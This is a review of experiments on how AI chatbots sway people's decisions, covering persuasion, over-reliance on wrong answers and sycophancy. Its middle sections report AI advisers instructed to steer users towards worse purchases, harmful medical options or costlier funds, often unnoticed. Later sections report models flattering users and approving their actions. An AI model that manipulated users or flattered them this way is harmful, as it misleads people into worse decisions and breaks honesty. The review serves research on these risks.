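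People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were more persuaded. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino's explanation is that arguing makes people think of reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens the belief. For example, someone who answers a case for evening exercise with "but it's easier to get motivated in the morning" gives themselves another reason to prefer mornings.

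Tomaino and Jung found that people argue less with an AI because they think it is harder to persuade than a person. Changing someone's mind is satisfying, so there seems to be little point in arguing with an AI that can't be persuaded. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or explicitly gave them the goal of persuading it, participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank.

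The AI also lost its relative advantage when the researchers replaced the conversation with a message that participants could not answer. This fits the explanation, because nobody can argue with a fixed message, whoever wrote it. It also suggests that an "AI" label might matter little on a leaflet. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a German experiment in which such a label on a short nutrition text made almost no difference. This is weak support, though, because only about 42% of people who read the labelled text reported that it mentioned a source.

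Tomaino and Jung's result is compatible with the donation experiment. Everyone who talked to the LLM in that experiment knew it was an AI, but it mostly endorsed their plans, so they had little to argue against. Users' reluctance to argue should matter most when the AI recommends something different from what they want.

### Advising and persuading

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a second donation experiment, in which the AI tried to persuade people to donate. The researchers gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional canvassers, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The researchers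 paid them £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the most persuasive. They instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, an increase more than three times as large. Claude increased both the share of people who donated and the amount that donors gave.

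The table shows the effects in both experiments as percentage points of the money available, compared with no adviser in the first experiment and with the neutral conversation in the second.

| | *People prefer AI to human advice* | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the AI | Advise on the decision | Persuade people to donate |
| Money to divide | £97, if the person won a lottery | £1 |
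| Human comparison | Other participants | Professional canvassers |
| Did the researchers tell people whether they were talking to an AI? | Yes | No |
| Effect of the AI on donations | −5 (could be chance) | +21 |
| Effect of the humans on donations | −2 (could be chance) | +7 |

The smaller sample in the first experiment cannot explain why it found no increase from the AI. An effect of 21 points would have been about £20, far outside the range consistent with its results, though the experiment might have missed an effect as small as the canvassers'.

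The most obvious explanation is the AI's aim. An adviser with nothing to promote helps people with the plans they bring, so its effects on different people can cancel out, while a persuader's effects add up because it pushes everyone in the same direction. The human results also fit this explanation, because the canvassers raised donations and the human advisers did not.

But the two experiments also differed in their models, charities and stakes. Giving up 21 pence of a small bonus is easier than giving up £20, even if the £20 is only a possible prize. Neither experiment varied the instructions while keeping the rest the same. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. In its investment experiment, a chatbot moved choices towards whichever of two funds it promoted, more effectively than human advisers with a financial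 incentive did. The chatbot's aim therefore probably explains much of the difference between the donation results. A clean test would use one model, one charity and one sum of money, and tell the model to persuade some donors but not others.

Hackenburg and colleagues also investigated why AI is more persuasive than people, using conversations about British political issues. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37, and groups that made more of these claims were more persuasive.

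Writing more text is not enough by itself, since the LLM in the first donation experiment wrote eight times as much as the human advisers and still did not raise donations. Slowing the AI down also made it seem more human, which complicates the comparison with debaters. If Tomaino and Jung are right, people may have argued more with the slower version because they were less sure it was an AI.

When the researchers gave the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of either Claude or the canvassers on generosity.

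### Conversation and fixed text

An AI can influence how people think about a decision without aiming to. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) studied this in a preregistered experiment with 200 American adults. Participants read real dilemmas and wrote advice for the people facing them. In one, a person must choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner is happy.

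Each participant considered a different dilemma in each of three rounds. The first and third rounds involved no AI. In the second, 150 people discussed the dilemma with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to help participants reason but not to recommend an action or advocate any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words on the same dilemma.

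After writing their advice in each round, participants read short descriptions of people and rated how similar each person was to themselves, from 1 to 6. From these ratings, the researchers calculated how much more weight participants gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, than to social ones, such as security and caring for others. They then compared the changes in the two groups:

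effect of conversation = (score after chatting − score in round one) − (score after reading − score in round one)

The effect is the chat group's change in score minus the reading group's, so a rise of 0.3 in the chat group and a fall of 0.1 in the reading group would give an effect of 0.4. Subtracting the reading group's change removes the influence of anything both groups experienced, such as practice with the questionnaire. The effects for the three models were between 0.31 and 0.43, a small to medium shift towards personal values. By the third round, the difference from the reading group was close to zero.

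The researchers designed the fixed text to restate facts and considerations already in the dilemma, while the chatbots were free to raise new ones. The shift could have come from either the exchange itself or the additional content, so this result does not show that conversation has more influence than the same content in a fixed form. The practical effect is also uncertain, because the researchers did not score whether people's advice favoured the personal or the social option.

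*Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging* (Sehgal et al., 2025) reports a trial with 930 parents in the United States, Canada and the UK who were hesitant about the HPV vaccine, which protects against several cancers. Some parents talked with one of two chatbots for three minutes, some read official public health material, and some received no message.

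The chatbots raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate their children by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with no message. They raised it no more than the official material did, and the chatbot that wrote short, conversational replies raised it significantly less. The chatbots' effect had faded 15 days later, while the effect of the official material persisted. The chatbots would have looked like a promising way to increase vaccination if they had been compared only with no message.

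The result is the opposite for political persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), a very large study by Hackenburg and colleagues that involved the UK AI Security Institute, found that conversations with AI changed people's opinions roughly 40 to 50% more than a static persuasive message of about 200 words written by an AI. Rahman and colleagues cite similar evidence that an interactive writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate moved attitudes more than the same suggestions did as static text.

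The quality and length of the text could account for much of the disagreement. Health agencies prepare their material carefully to answer common worries about a vaccine, and a three-minute chat may cover fewer of them. A 200-word political message leaves out much more, which a conversation can supply. Text can also persuade without any exchange. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that donation appeals by LLMs outperformed appeals by people.

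The effect of the amount of information is therefore hard to separate from the effect of being able to reply. A study could separate them by showing each reader the full transcript of someone else's conversation. Readers would see the same words as the original user but could not object or ask about their own situation. If readers changed their decisions as much as the original users did, being able to reply would have added little.

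### Blind ratings of written advice

In many studies, people rate advice without knowing who wrote it, and the researchers don't measure what anyone decides. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they collected two highly rated replies from the forum and generated one reply each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters had experience giving advice, for example as teachers, fitness coaches or counsellors.

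Raters ranked both GPT-4o and GPT-5 above even the most popular human reply, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The raters could often tell which replies came from an AI but preferred them anyway.

This study is good evidence that the models' advice reads well to experienced people, but it doesn't show that the advice leads to better decisions, because nobody had to follow it. Raters who score advice for long-term benefit are predicting what would happen to a stranger. Clear and supportive advice may be easier to follow, but the plan it recommends can still be wrong.

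Ratings often do not correspond to other outcomes, as in the first donation experiment. Participants in that experiment also considered advisers who agreed with them less manipulative, whether the adviser was a person or an LLM. In the value study, people's opinions of the chatbot did not predict how much their priorities shifted. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

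To test the Reddit advice directly, researchers could send each person who asks for help one of the four replies at random, then check a few weeks later whether they had kept up the habit they wanted to build.

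## Experiments in which the chatbot gives wrong or biased advice

Researchers can detect over-reliance only when following the advice leads to a worse decision, so they arrange for the advice to be wrong. Some choose questions that a model gets wrong without being told to. Others instruct a model to recommend a worse option and argue for it.

Both methods need a known right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured deference without one. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points the specialists had to choose between two defensible options, and a coin toss decided which one the agent favoured. If the specialists had ignored the agent, they would have agreed with it about half the time, but they agreed with it 86% of the time. More than half later rated the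 recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. The same method would suit a personal decision such as whether to change jobs.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer can admit it, and may then look further or ask someone better informed. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether people still admit not knowing when an AI offers an answer. Their five experiments, with 3,132 people, used six film questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

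| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined to answer: without AI, with AI | Correct: without AI, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36%, 6% | – |
| 1b | No | 44%, 3% | – |
| 2 | No | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% |
| 3 | No | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% |
| 4 | No | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% |

Across the unpaid groups in experiments 2 to 4, access to the AI cut correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the first four experiments, participants chose whether to ask the AI. In the last, its answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results, and the effect was similar. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, access to the AI raised it from 37.7 to 73.5 on a 100-point scale among people paid for accuracy, and by even more among those who were not.

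The AI must have displaced some correct answers as well as "I don't know" responses, because the number of correct answers also fell. In the unpaid groups in experiment 3, participants without AI got 28 of every 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and declined to answer the other 32. With AI, they got 11 right and 87 wrong, and declined 2. Of the 47 additional wrong answers, 30 correspond to the drop in declined questions and 17 to the drop in correct answers.

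Participants had little reason to expect such bad advice. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others, so trusting an AI about film trivia is not foolish in general. The rise in participants' confidence is harder to justify, because some of them must have had a hunch that differed from the AI's answer, and such a conflict normally makes people less sure.

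### Paying people to be right

In the paid groups, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline more often, but less so when they had the AI. The data did not support this prediction. In experiment 3, which repeated the payment rule with every question, payment raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it. The gap between these two increases could be due to chance.

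Payment raised AI users' share of correct answers from 11% to 16% in experiment 3 and from 7% to 14% in experiment 4. The AI's answers were equally bad whether or not people were paid, so the paid participants must have relied on them less. In experiment 3, they also asked for the AI's answer less often, an average of 4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27.

Even so, most of the harm remained. For every 100 questions in experiment 3, paid participants with the AI got 16 right and about 76 wrong, and lost $6.00. Those without it got 27 right and about 32 wrong, and lost 50 cents. AI users could have avoided their loss by declining every question. Larger sums might make people more careful, but these experiments did not test them.

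### Cognitive surrender

Film details are hard to check from memory, even for a participant who doubted the AI. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers that anyone who doubts them can check with simple arithmetic. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20, so the ball costs 5p.

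Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people and secretly varied whether the AI's answers were right. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the AI was ChatGPT with GPT-4o. Marcoccia and colleagues report that participants who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. Neither payment for accuracy nor time pressure removed the pattern.

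Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of both their intuition and their own reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool to assist their reasoning but don't hand over the judgement itself. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* gives using a calculator as an example of offloading.

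The distinction is useful but hard to observe, because a count of wrong answers includes both people who accepted the AI's answer without thinking and people who thought about its explanation and found it convincing. Shaw and Nave also propose that AI is a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation. Their results can be explained without this theory, since older research on automation already found that people scrutinise a machine less as they come to trust it.

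### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied AI advisers that were instructed to push people towards a particular choice. The AI in the experiments above was wrong but had no such instruction. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in September 2026. Its 233 participants each considered three hypothetical situations. Some chose purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend or criticism at work.

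Each situation had one best option and three worse ones. The worse purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over the buyer's budget, and one with a costly subscription. The worse responses to emotional problems were avoidance, venting without reflection, and self-blame. Participants rated all four options, exchanged messages with an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

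All the advisers ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's personality scores. The researchers instructed the neutral adviser to act in the user's interest. They gave a second adviser the hidden goal of earning points, with 100 if the user chose a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options and 0 for the best one. A third adviser had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

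| | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a worse option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: called the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a worse option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
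| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional problems: called the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Emotional problems: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

These figures come from the results section of the preprint. Its abstract gives different ones for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral adviser and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim, a difference of about 27 points instead of 33. For the journal version, Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports shifts of up to 38 points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems, with the odds of preferring the inferior option rising five to eight times. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) says people chose bad options five to eight times more often, which exaggerates the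 effect. In the table, the hidden aim raised harmful switches on emotional problems from 12.8% to 42.3%, which makes the odds five times as high but the switches only 3.3 times as frequent.

The list of tactics did not make harmful switches more common, although more buyers noticed something suspicious. A company could therefore steer its customers without expertise in manipulation, by giving its chatbot an aim other than serving them. GPT-4o may well have used some of the same tactics without the list, since its training text contains many examples of salesmanship.

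When the advice was about emotional problems, people called the neutral adviser and the adviser with only a hidden aim helpful almost equally often. But the adviser with the hidden aim led them to a worse option more than three times as often as the neutral one did.

Purchases may have been easier to influence because, as Sabour and colleagues suggest, people think of an AI as objective about products. Participants also had less knowledge of their own to use. Most adults have some idea of how to treat an angry friend, but participants could know only the description of an unbranded, fictional fitness tracker. A real buyer could look for reviews and might become suspicious if there were none.

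More than a quarter of purchase decisions switched to a worse option after a conversation with the neutral adviser. GPT-4o may have given poor advice, or people may have changed their minds on a second look. The study also lacked a group that rated the options twice with no adviser, which would have distinguished between these explanations.

### Doctors and bad advice

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing the subject helps people resist a chatbot's harmful advice. They had 225 physicians make decisions about cases from neurocritical care, the physicians' own field. Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, one that made it steer them towards correct options and one that made it steer them towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed on which options were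 correct and which were harmful.

The physicians made harmful decisions at 2% of the targeted points when the model steered them well and at 49% when it steered them badly. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%, and more experienced physicians were not clearly less affected. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision when steered badly, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering.

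The experiment compared good steering with bad steering, so it doesn't show how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. It is still strong evidence that expertise isn't enough to detect when a model is steering someone toward the wrong treatment. Most people who consult a chatbot about their health know far less about medicine than these physicians.

### Choosing between two index funds

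Greubel and colleagues used a task with real money and a mathematically correct answer. Participants first decided how much of a 100-unit allowance to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictional index but charged different fees. One charged 2 units per payment plus 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units per payment plus 3% of the final value.

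Because both funds tracked the same index, the fees alone determined which was better:

amount that counts towards the final value = (payment − commission) × (1 − final percentage fee)

For payments of 50 units, the first fund gives (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 and the second (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7, so the first is better. For payments of 100, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2, so the second is better. The better choice changes at about 67 units. Which fund is better doesn't depend on how the index performs or how much risk the investor likes, so anyone who chose the worse fund made a mistake.

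The experiment ran in April and May 2026 and had 3,700 participants, including those who played advisers and banks. The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini and had access to the fees and the amount the person was investing. The researchers randomly instructed it to promote one of the two funds. Human advisers earned a £2.50 commission if the investor chose the fund they had to promote.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
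|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial expertise | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Human who worked as a financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The same chatbot could raise this share by more than 20 percentage points or cut it by almost 30. Professional advisers were nearly as effective as the chatbot at promoting the worse fund, and the difference could be due to chance. Most investors sent a single message, and both the chatbot and the advisers usually replied with a clear recommendation and an argument about fees.

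Greubel and colleagues doubt that financial literacy alone protects people from biased advice. Among people who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only about 48% did when the chatbot promoted the worse one. This group may have understood less than the 87.7% suggests, because among people who invested smaller amounts, only 28.1% chose correctly without advice, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Many people may simply have picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, which was the right choice for large investments and the wrong one for small ones. If so, the chatbot may often have led people to abandon a rule of thumb that happened to work rather than a sound calculation.

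The amounts at stake were also tiny. If the index grew at its average rate, choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 9 pence, whatever amount they had invested. Participants did not know this when they chose, but they knew the choice involved only a few pounds, and they might have checked the fees more carefully if they had been choosing a pension.

### Telling investors about the bank's interest

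Greubel and colleagues found that a bank's chatbot influenced investors as much as a neutrally presented one. Another participant played the bank and received a £2.50 bonus if the investor chose the promoted fund. The researchers told investors that this participant's bonus depended on their choice, and had expected them to be more sceptical of the bank's chatbot.

The disclosure did not state which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so investors who wanted to correct for the bias couldn't tell which direction to correct in. Ignoring the chatbot would have meant losing good advice as often as bad. A notice that named the promoted fund might have had more effect, but Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2026) in which explicit labels on sponsored products did not significantly reduce a persuasive chatbot's influence. In a University of Bayreuth press release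 (2026), Herweg, who co-wrote the paper, argues that transparency is not enough and that providers should have to align their AI's advice with customers' interests.

### Evidence that people notice bad advice

People do not follow every recommendation. In the index-fund experiment, 36.3% of investors chose the worse fund when they had no advice. Good advice from the neutrally presented chatbot reduced this share by 23.5 percentage points, which means it corrected about 65% of the people who would otherwise have chosen wrongly. Bad advice from the same chatbot raised the share by 29.3 points, misleading about 46% of those who would otherwise have chosen correctly. Human advisers without financial expertise corrected 45% and misled 23%. These estimates assume that the advice did not move anyone away from the recommended fund. They suggest that investors could distinguish good advice from bad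 to some extent, perhaps because the case for the worse fund was weaker or because people who had the right answer kept it.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People adopted badly justified advice less often, which is evidence that they don't accept whatever an AI recommends.

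*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* found that people care about more than whether an adviser agrees with their decision. Participants considered a dilemma and chose which of several AI advisers to ask about it. In 40% of cases they picked one that shared their reasons but reached a different decision, in 29% one that reached the same decision for different reasons, and in 31% one that agreed on both. Many people, then, want to hear a case against their own choice, at least from an adviser that shares their values. But choosing such an adviser doesn't mean they would notice its mistakes.

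These findings are compatible with the large effects of planted advice. Readers can notice that a justification is weak without knowing whether the conclusion is true, so those who judge advice by its reasoning will reject some bad advice but still accept well-argued mistakes. A chatbot can usually write a plausible argument for either side. The advisers in the experiments by Sabour and colleagues and by Greubel and colleagues wrote such arguments on instruction, often for people who could not easily check the claims.

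### Error rates in ordinary use

On most questions, deployed models are wrong much less often than the AIs in these experiments were. When Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini 1,000 times which fund was better, without telling it to promote either, it was right 99% of the time. The harm to be expected in ordinary use depends on both the error rate and how often people follow the errors:

expected harm per question = error rate × share of errors that people follow × cost of following an error

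The table leaves out the cost and shows how many wrong decisions would result from 100 questions.

| | People follow 90% of errors | People follow 45% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is wrong 20% of the time | 18 | 9 |
| Chatbot is wrong 2% of the time | 1.8 | 0.9 |

If a chatbot makes a tenth as many errors and its users follow the same share of them, the errors cause a tenth as much harm. But people may check a chatbot's answers less as it gets better. If its error rate fell from 20% to 10% while the share of errors users followed rose from 45% to 90%, they would still make 9 wrong decisions per 100 questions. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

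A full account also has to include the good advice. In the index-fund experiment:

share who choose the better fund = (1 − error rate) × 87.2% + error rate × 34.4%

If the chatbot were wrong 1% of the time, 86.7% of investors would choose the better fund, compared with the 63.7% who did so without advice. It would have to be wrong about 45% of the time before it left investors worse off. These estimates assume that accidental errors would persuade people as much as deliberate promotion does. But if a bank used the chatbot to promote one fund to everyone, and that fund was the worse choice for half of them, 60.8% would choose the better fund, slightly fewer than without advice.

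An average error rate can also hide frequent errors on the questions where mistakes matter most. In clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended too little care about half the time. If patients who would otherwise have gone to hospital followed that wrong advice only half the time, about a quarter of them would miss the care they needed.

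## Experiments on chatbots that agree with the user

In the experiments with planted advice, researchers chose which option the chatbot promoted. A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with what they already think, so two people on opposite sides of a quarrel may each come away thinking they were right.

Early tests of sycophancy (undue agreement or flattery) checked whether a model would accept a false claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied social sycophancy, which is undue approval of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can show social sycophancy while contradicting the user. For example, if someone writes that they think they did something wrong and the model replies that they did what was right for them, it has rejected the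 claim but approved of the person.

Training probably contributes to chatbots' tendency to agree with users. Developers adjust models to produce replies that people rate highly, and people tend to like hearing that they are right, so a model can learn to agree even when a correction would serve the user better. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026), a letter to *Science*, calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on user preferences.

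### Measuring approval

Cheng and colleagues measured social sycophancy with the action endorsement rate:

action endorsement rate = replies that explicitly approve of the user's action ÷ (replies that explicitly approve + replies that explicitly disapprove)

If 30 replies approve, 10 disapprove and 60 do neither, the rate is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. The researchers left out replies that did neither because trained human labellers could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. GPT-4o did most of the labelling, and its labels for explicit approval and for disapproval agreed well with those of the human labellers.

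They applied the measure to 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, between March and August 2025. Their version of GPT-4o predates the update that drew a public backlash for excessive flattery.

| Prompts | Number | Human endorsement rate | Average model endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writer the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
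| Statements describing potentially harmful actions | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The paper's most quoted result is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did. This figure is a percentage-point gap from the requests for personal advice. The preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the underlying counts. Human advisers approved in 369 of their 943 explicit judgements, or 39.1%. The models' approval rates ranged from 77.2% to 94.3% and averaged 87.4%, which is about 48 points higher than the human rate and about 2.2 times as high. Reading the 49% as a ratio would put the models' rate at only 58%. The Decoder, a technology news site, interprets the figure correctly.

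The preprint's counts also show what the models did differently. These are shares of all the replies to requests for personal advice, including those that the endorsement rate leaves out:

| | Explicitly approved | Explicitly disapproved | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers | 12.3% | 19.2% | 68.5% |
| The 11 models together | 24.9% | 3.2% | 71.8% |

The models approved twice as often as people and disapproved a sixth as often. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice will usually get neither approval nor disapproval, but is much less likely to hear criticism than someone who asks people online.

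The other two datasets are harder to interpret. The human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers picked only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. In one, the writer had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins. A reader pointed out that parks without bins expect visitors to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up. But the models had to choose between two verdicts, so a model choosing at random would have sided with the writer half the time. The 51% figure shows that models often disagreed with the community. To show that they lean towards the user, researchers would also need to know how often models condemn writers whom the community cleared.

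The statements about harmful actions were single sentences taken from longer Reddit posts. In one, the writer considered falsely claiming to have sent some documents earlier. The 47% endorsement rate excludes most of the models' replies, and only about 10% of all replies explicitly approved of the action. GPT-5 explicitly approved of 284 of the 6,421 statements, or about 4%.

### Advice about a quarrel

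Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments on how a chatbot's approval affects people. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. One writer had announced a pregnancy at a family Christmas in the home of a sister-in-law who had miscarried three weeks earlier. Reddit users had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writers. Participants read either GPT-4o's approving reply or a version rewritten to say that they were in the wrong.

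In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable. It was polite in both cases.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right. They also rated their willingness to repair the relationship, measured by combining three questions about apologising, making things better and changing something about themselves. The table compares participants who received approval with those who received disapproval.

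| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source label varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Felt in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.53 points (43%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.45 points (28%) | −1.03 points (21%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The percentages are relative to the average rating in the disapproval group. In the live chat, a 25% rise means an average of about 5.2 instead of about 4.2. The effects were smaller in the live chat, perhaps because people had already formed a view of their own conflict, whereas readers of an imagined one had little else to base a view on.

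In their messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disapproval from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. In the live chat, the approving model mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the disapproving model.

Participants rated the approving model's replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat and the first experiment, they also said they were about 13% more likely to return to it, and they trusted it more, both to be capable (6 to 8%) and to be moral (6 to 9%).

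Neither a warmer tone nor the label on the advice changed how much approval affected people's judgement of the conflict. In the first experiment, half of the replies sounded like a close friend and half like a machine, but this made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the second, people who believed a human had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed an AI had, but approval swayed both groups about equally. Similarly, in Musso and Kappes's investment experiments, people who distrusted AI still followed its advice. Labelling advice as AI-written is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery.

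### What the experiments leave open

All three experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show which of the two changed people's views. If people in the live chat would have rated themselves 5.2 without any advice, approval had no effect and disapproval lowered the rating by a point. If they would have rated themselves 4.2, approval caused the whole difference. Stanford (2026) reports in its summary that users "became more convinced they were right", but participants gave their ratings only after the advice.

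Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group. When they tried neutral replies, participants often took the replies as approval. The researchers suggest that uncritical approval may leave people worse off than no advice would. Testing this would require a group that received no advice.

The approving model was the more realistic of the two. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations without telling them to take a side, both endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the approving model's than to the disapproving model's. The experiments' comparison may be about right for someone who would otherwise have talked to a blunt friend, but it is not very informative about someone who would have kept the matter to themselves.

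The live chat also had no independent judgment of who was at fault. The researchers chose ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, such as a partner's annoyance about a visit to an ex's art show. Some participants may have been right when the model told them they were wrong. An apology can restore a friendship, but people can also apologise too readily to someone who treats them badly. The experiments with imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm because the community had judged the writers to be at fault.

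### The choice of human comparison

In the letter, Meng accepts that approval affected participants but questions the human responses that were compared with the models' responses. In passages quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argues that popular online comments and expert replies may not resemble ordinary social life, where people also flatter each other. Meng adds that a less sycophantic chatbot may seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

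The objection is reasonable because Reddit users lose nothing by telling a stranger that they behaved badly, while a friend may stay quiet to keep the peace. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is right, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors, assistants and neutral outsiders. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as the baseline because many users expect a neutral opinion from an AI. They got similar results with crowdworkers in place of Reddit users, and they consider the comparison with close friends an open question.

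The donation experiment described earlier offers some support for them. Its human advisers approved of people's plans much less often than the LLM did, even though they were talking directly to the person they advised. But the advisers were strangers, so the result doesn't settle whether chatbots flatter people more than friends do.

Another commentary in *Science*, *In defense of social friction* (2026), has the one-line abstract "Sycophantic AI distorts social judgments and behaviors." The experiments support this claim if the judgements people reach after criticism count as undistorted.

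### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the group that the quarrel experiments lacked. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, most with real money at stake. The decisions included how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide money between a savings account and an investment fund, and how much tax someone owed.

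Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a lot or sending little. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the more sycophantic version had an added instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Chats lasted about three minutes and usually opened with a ready-made message describing the decision and the person's leaning.

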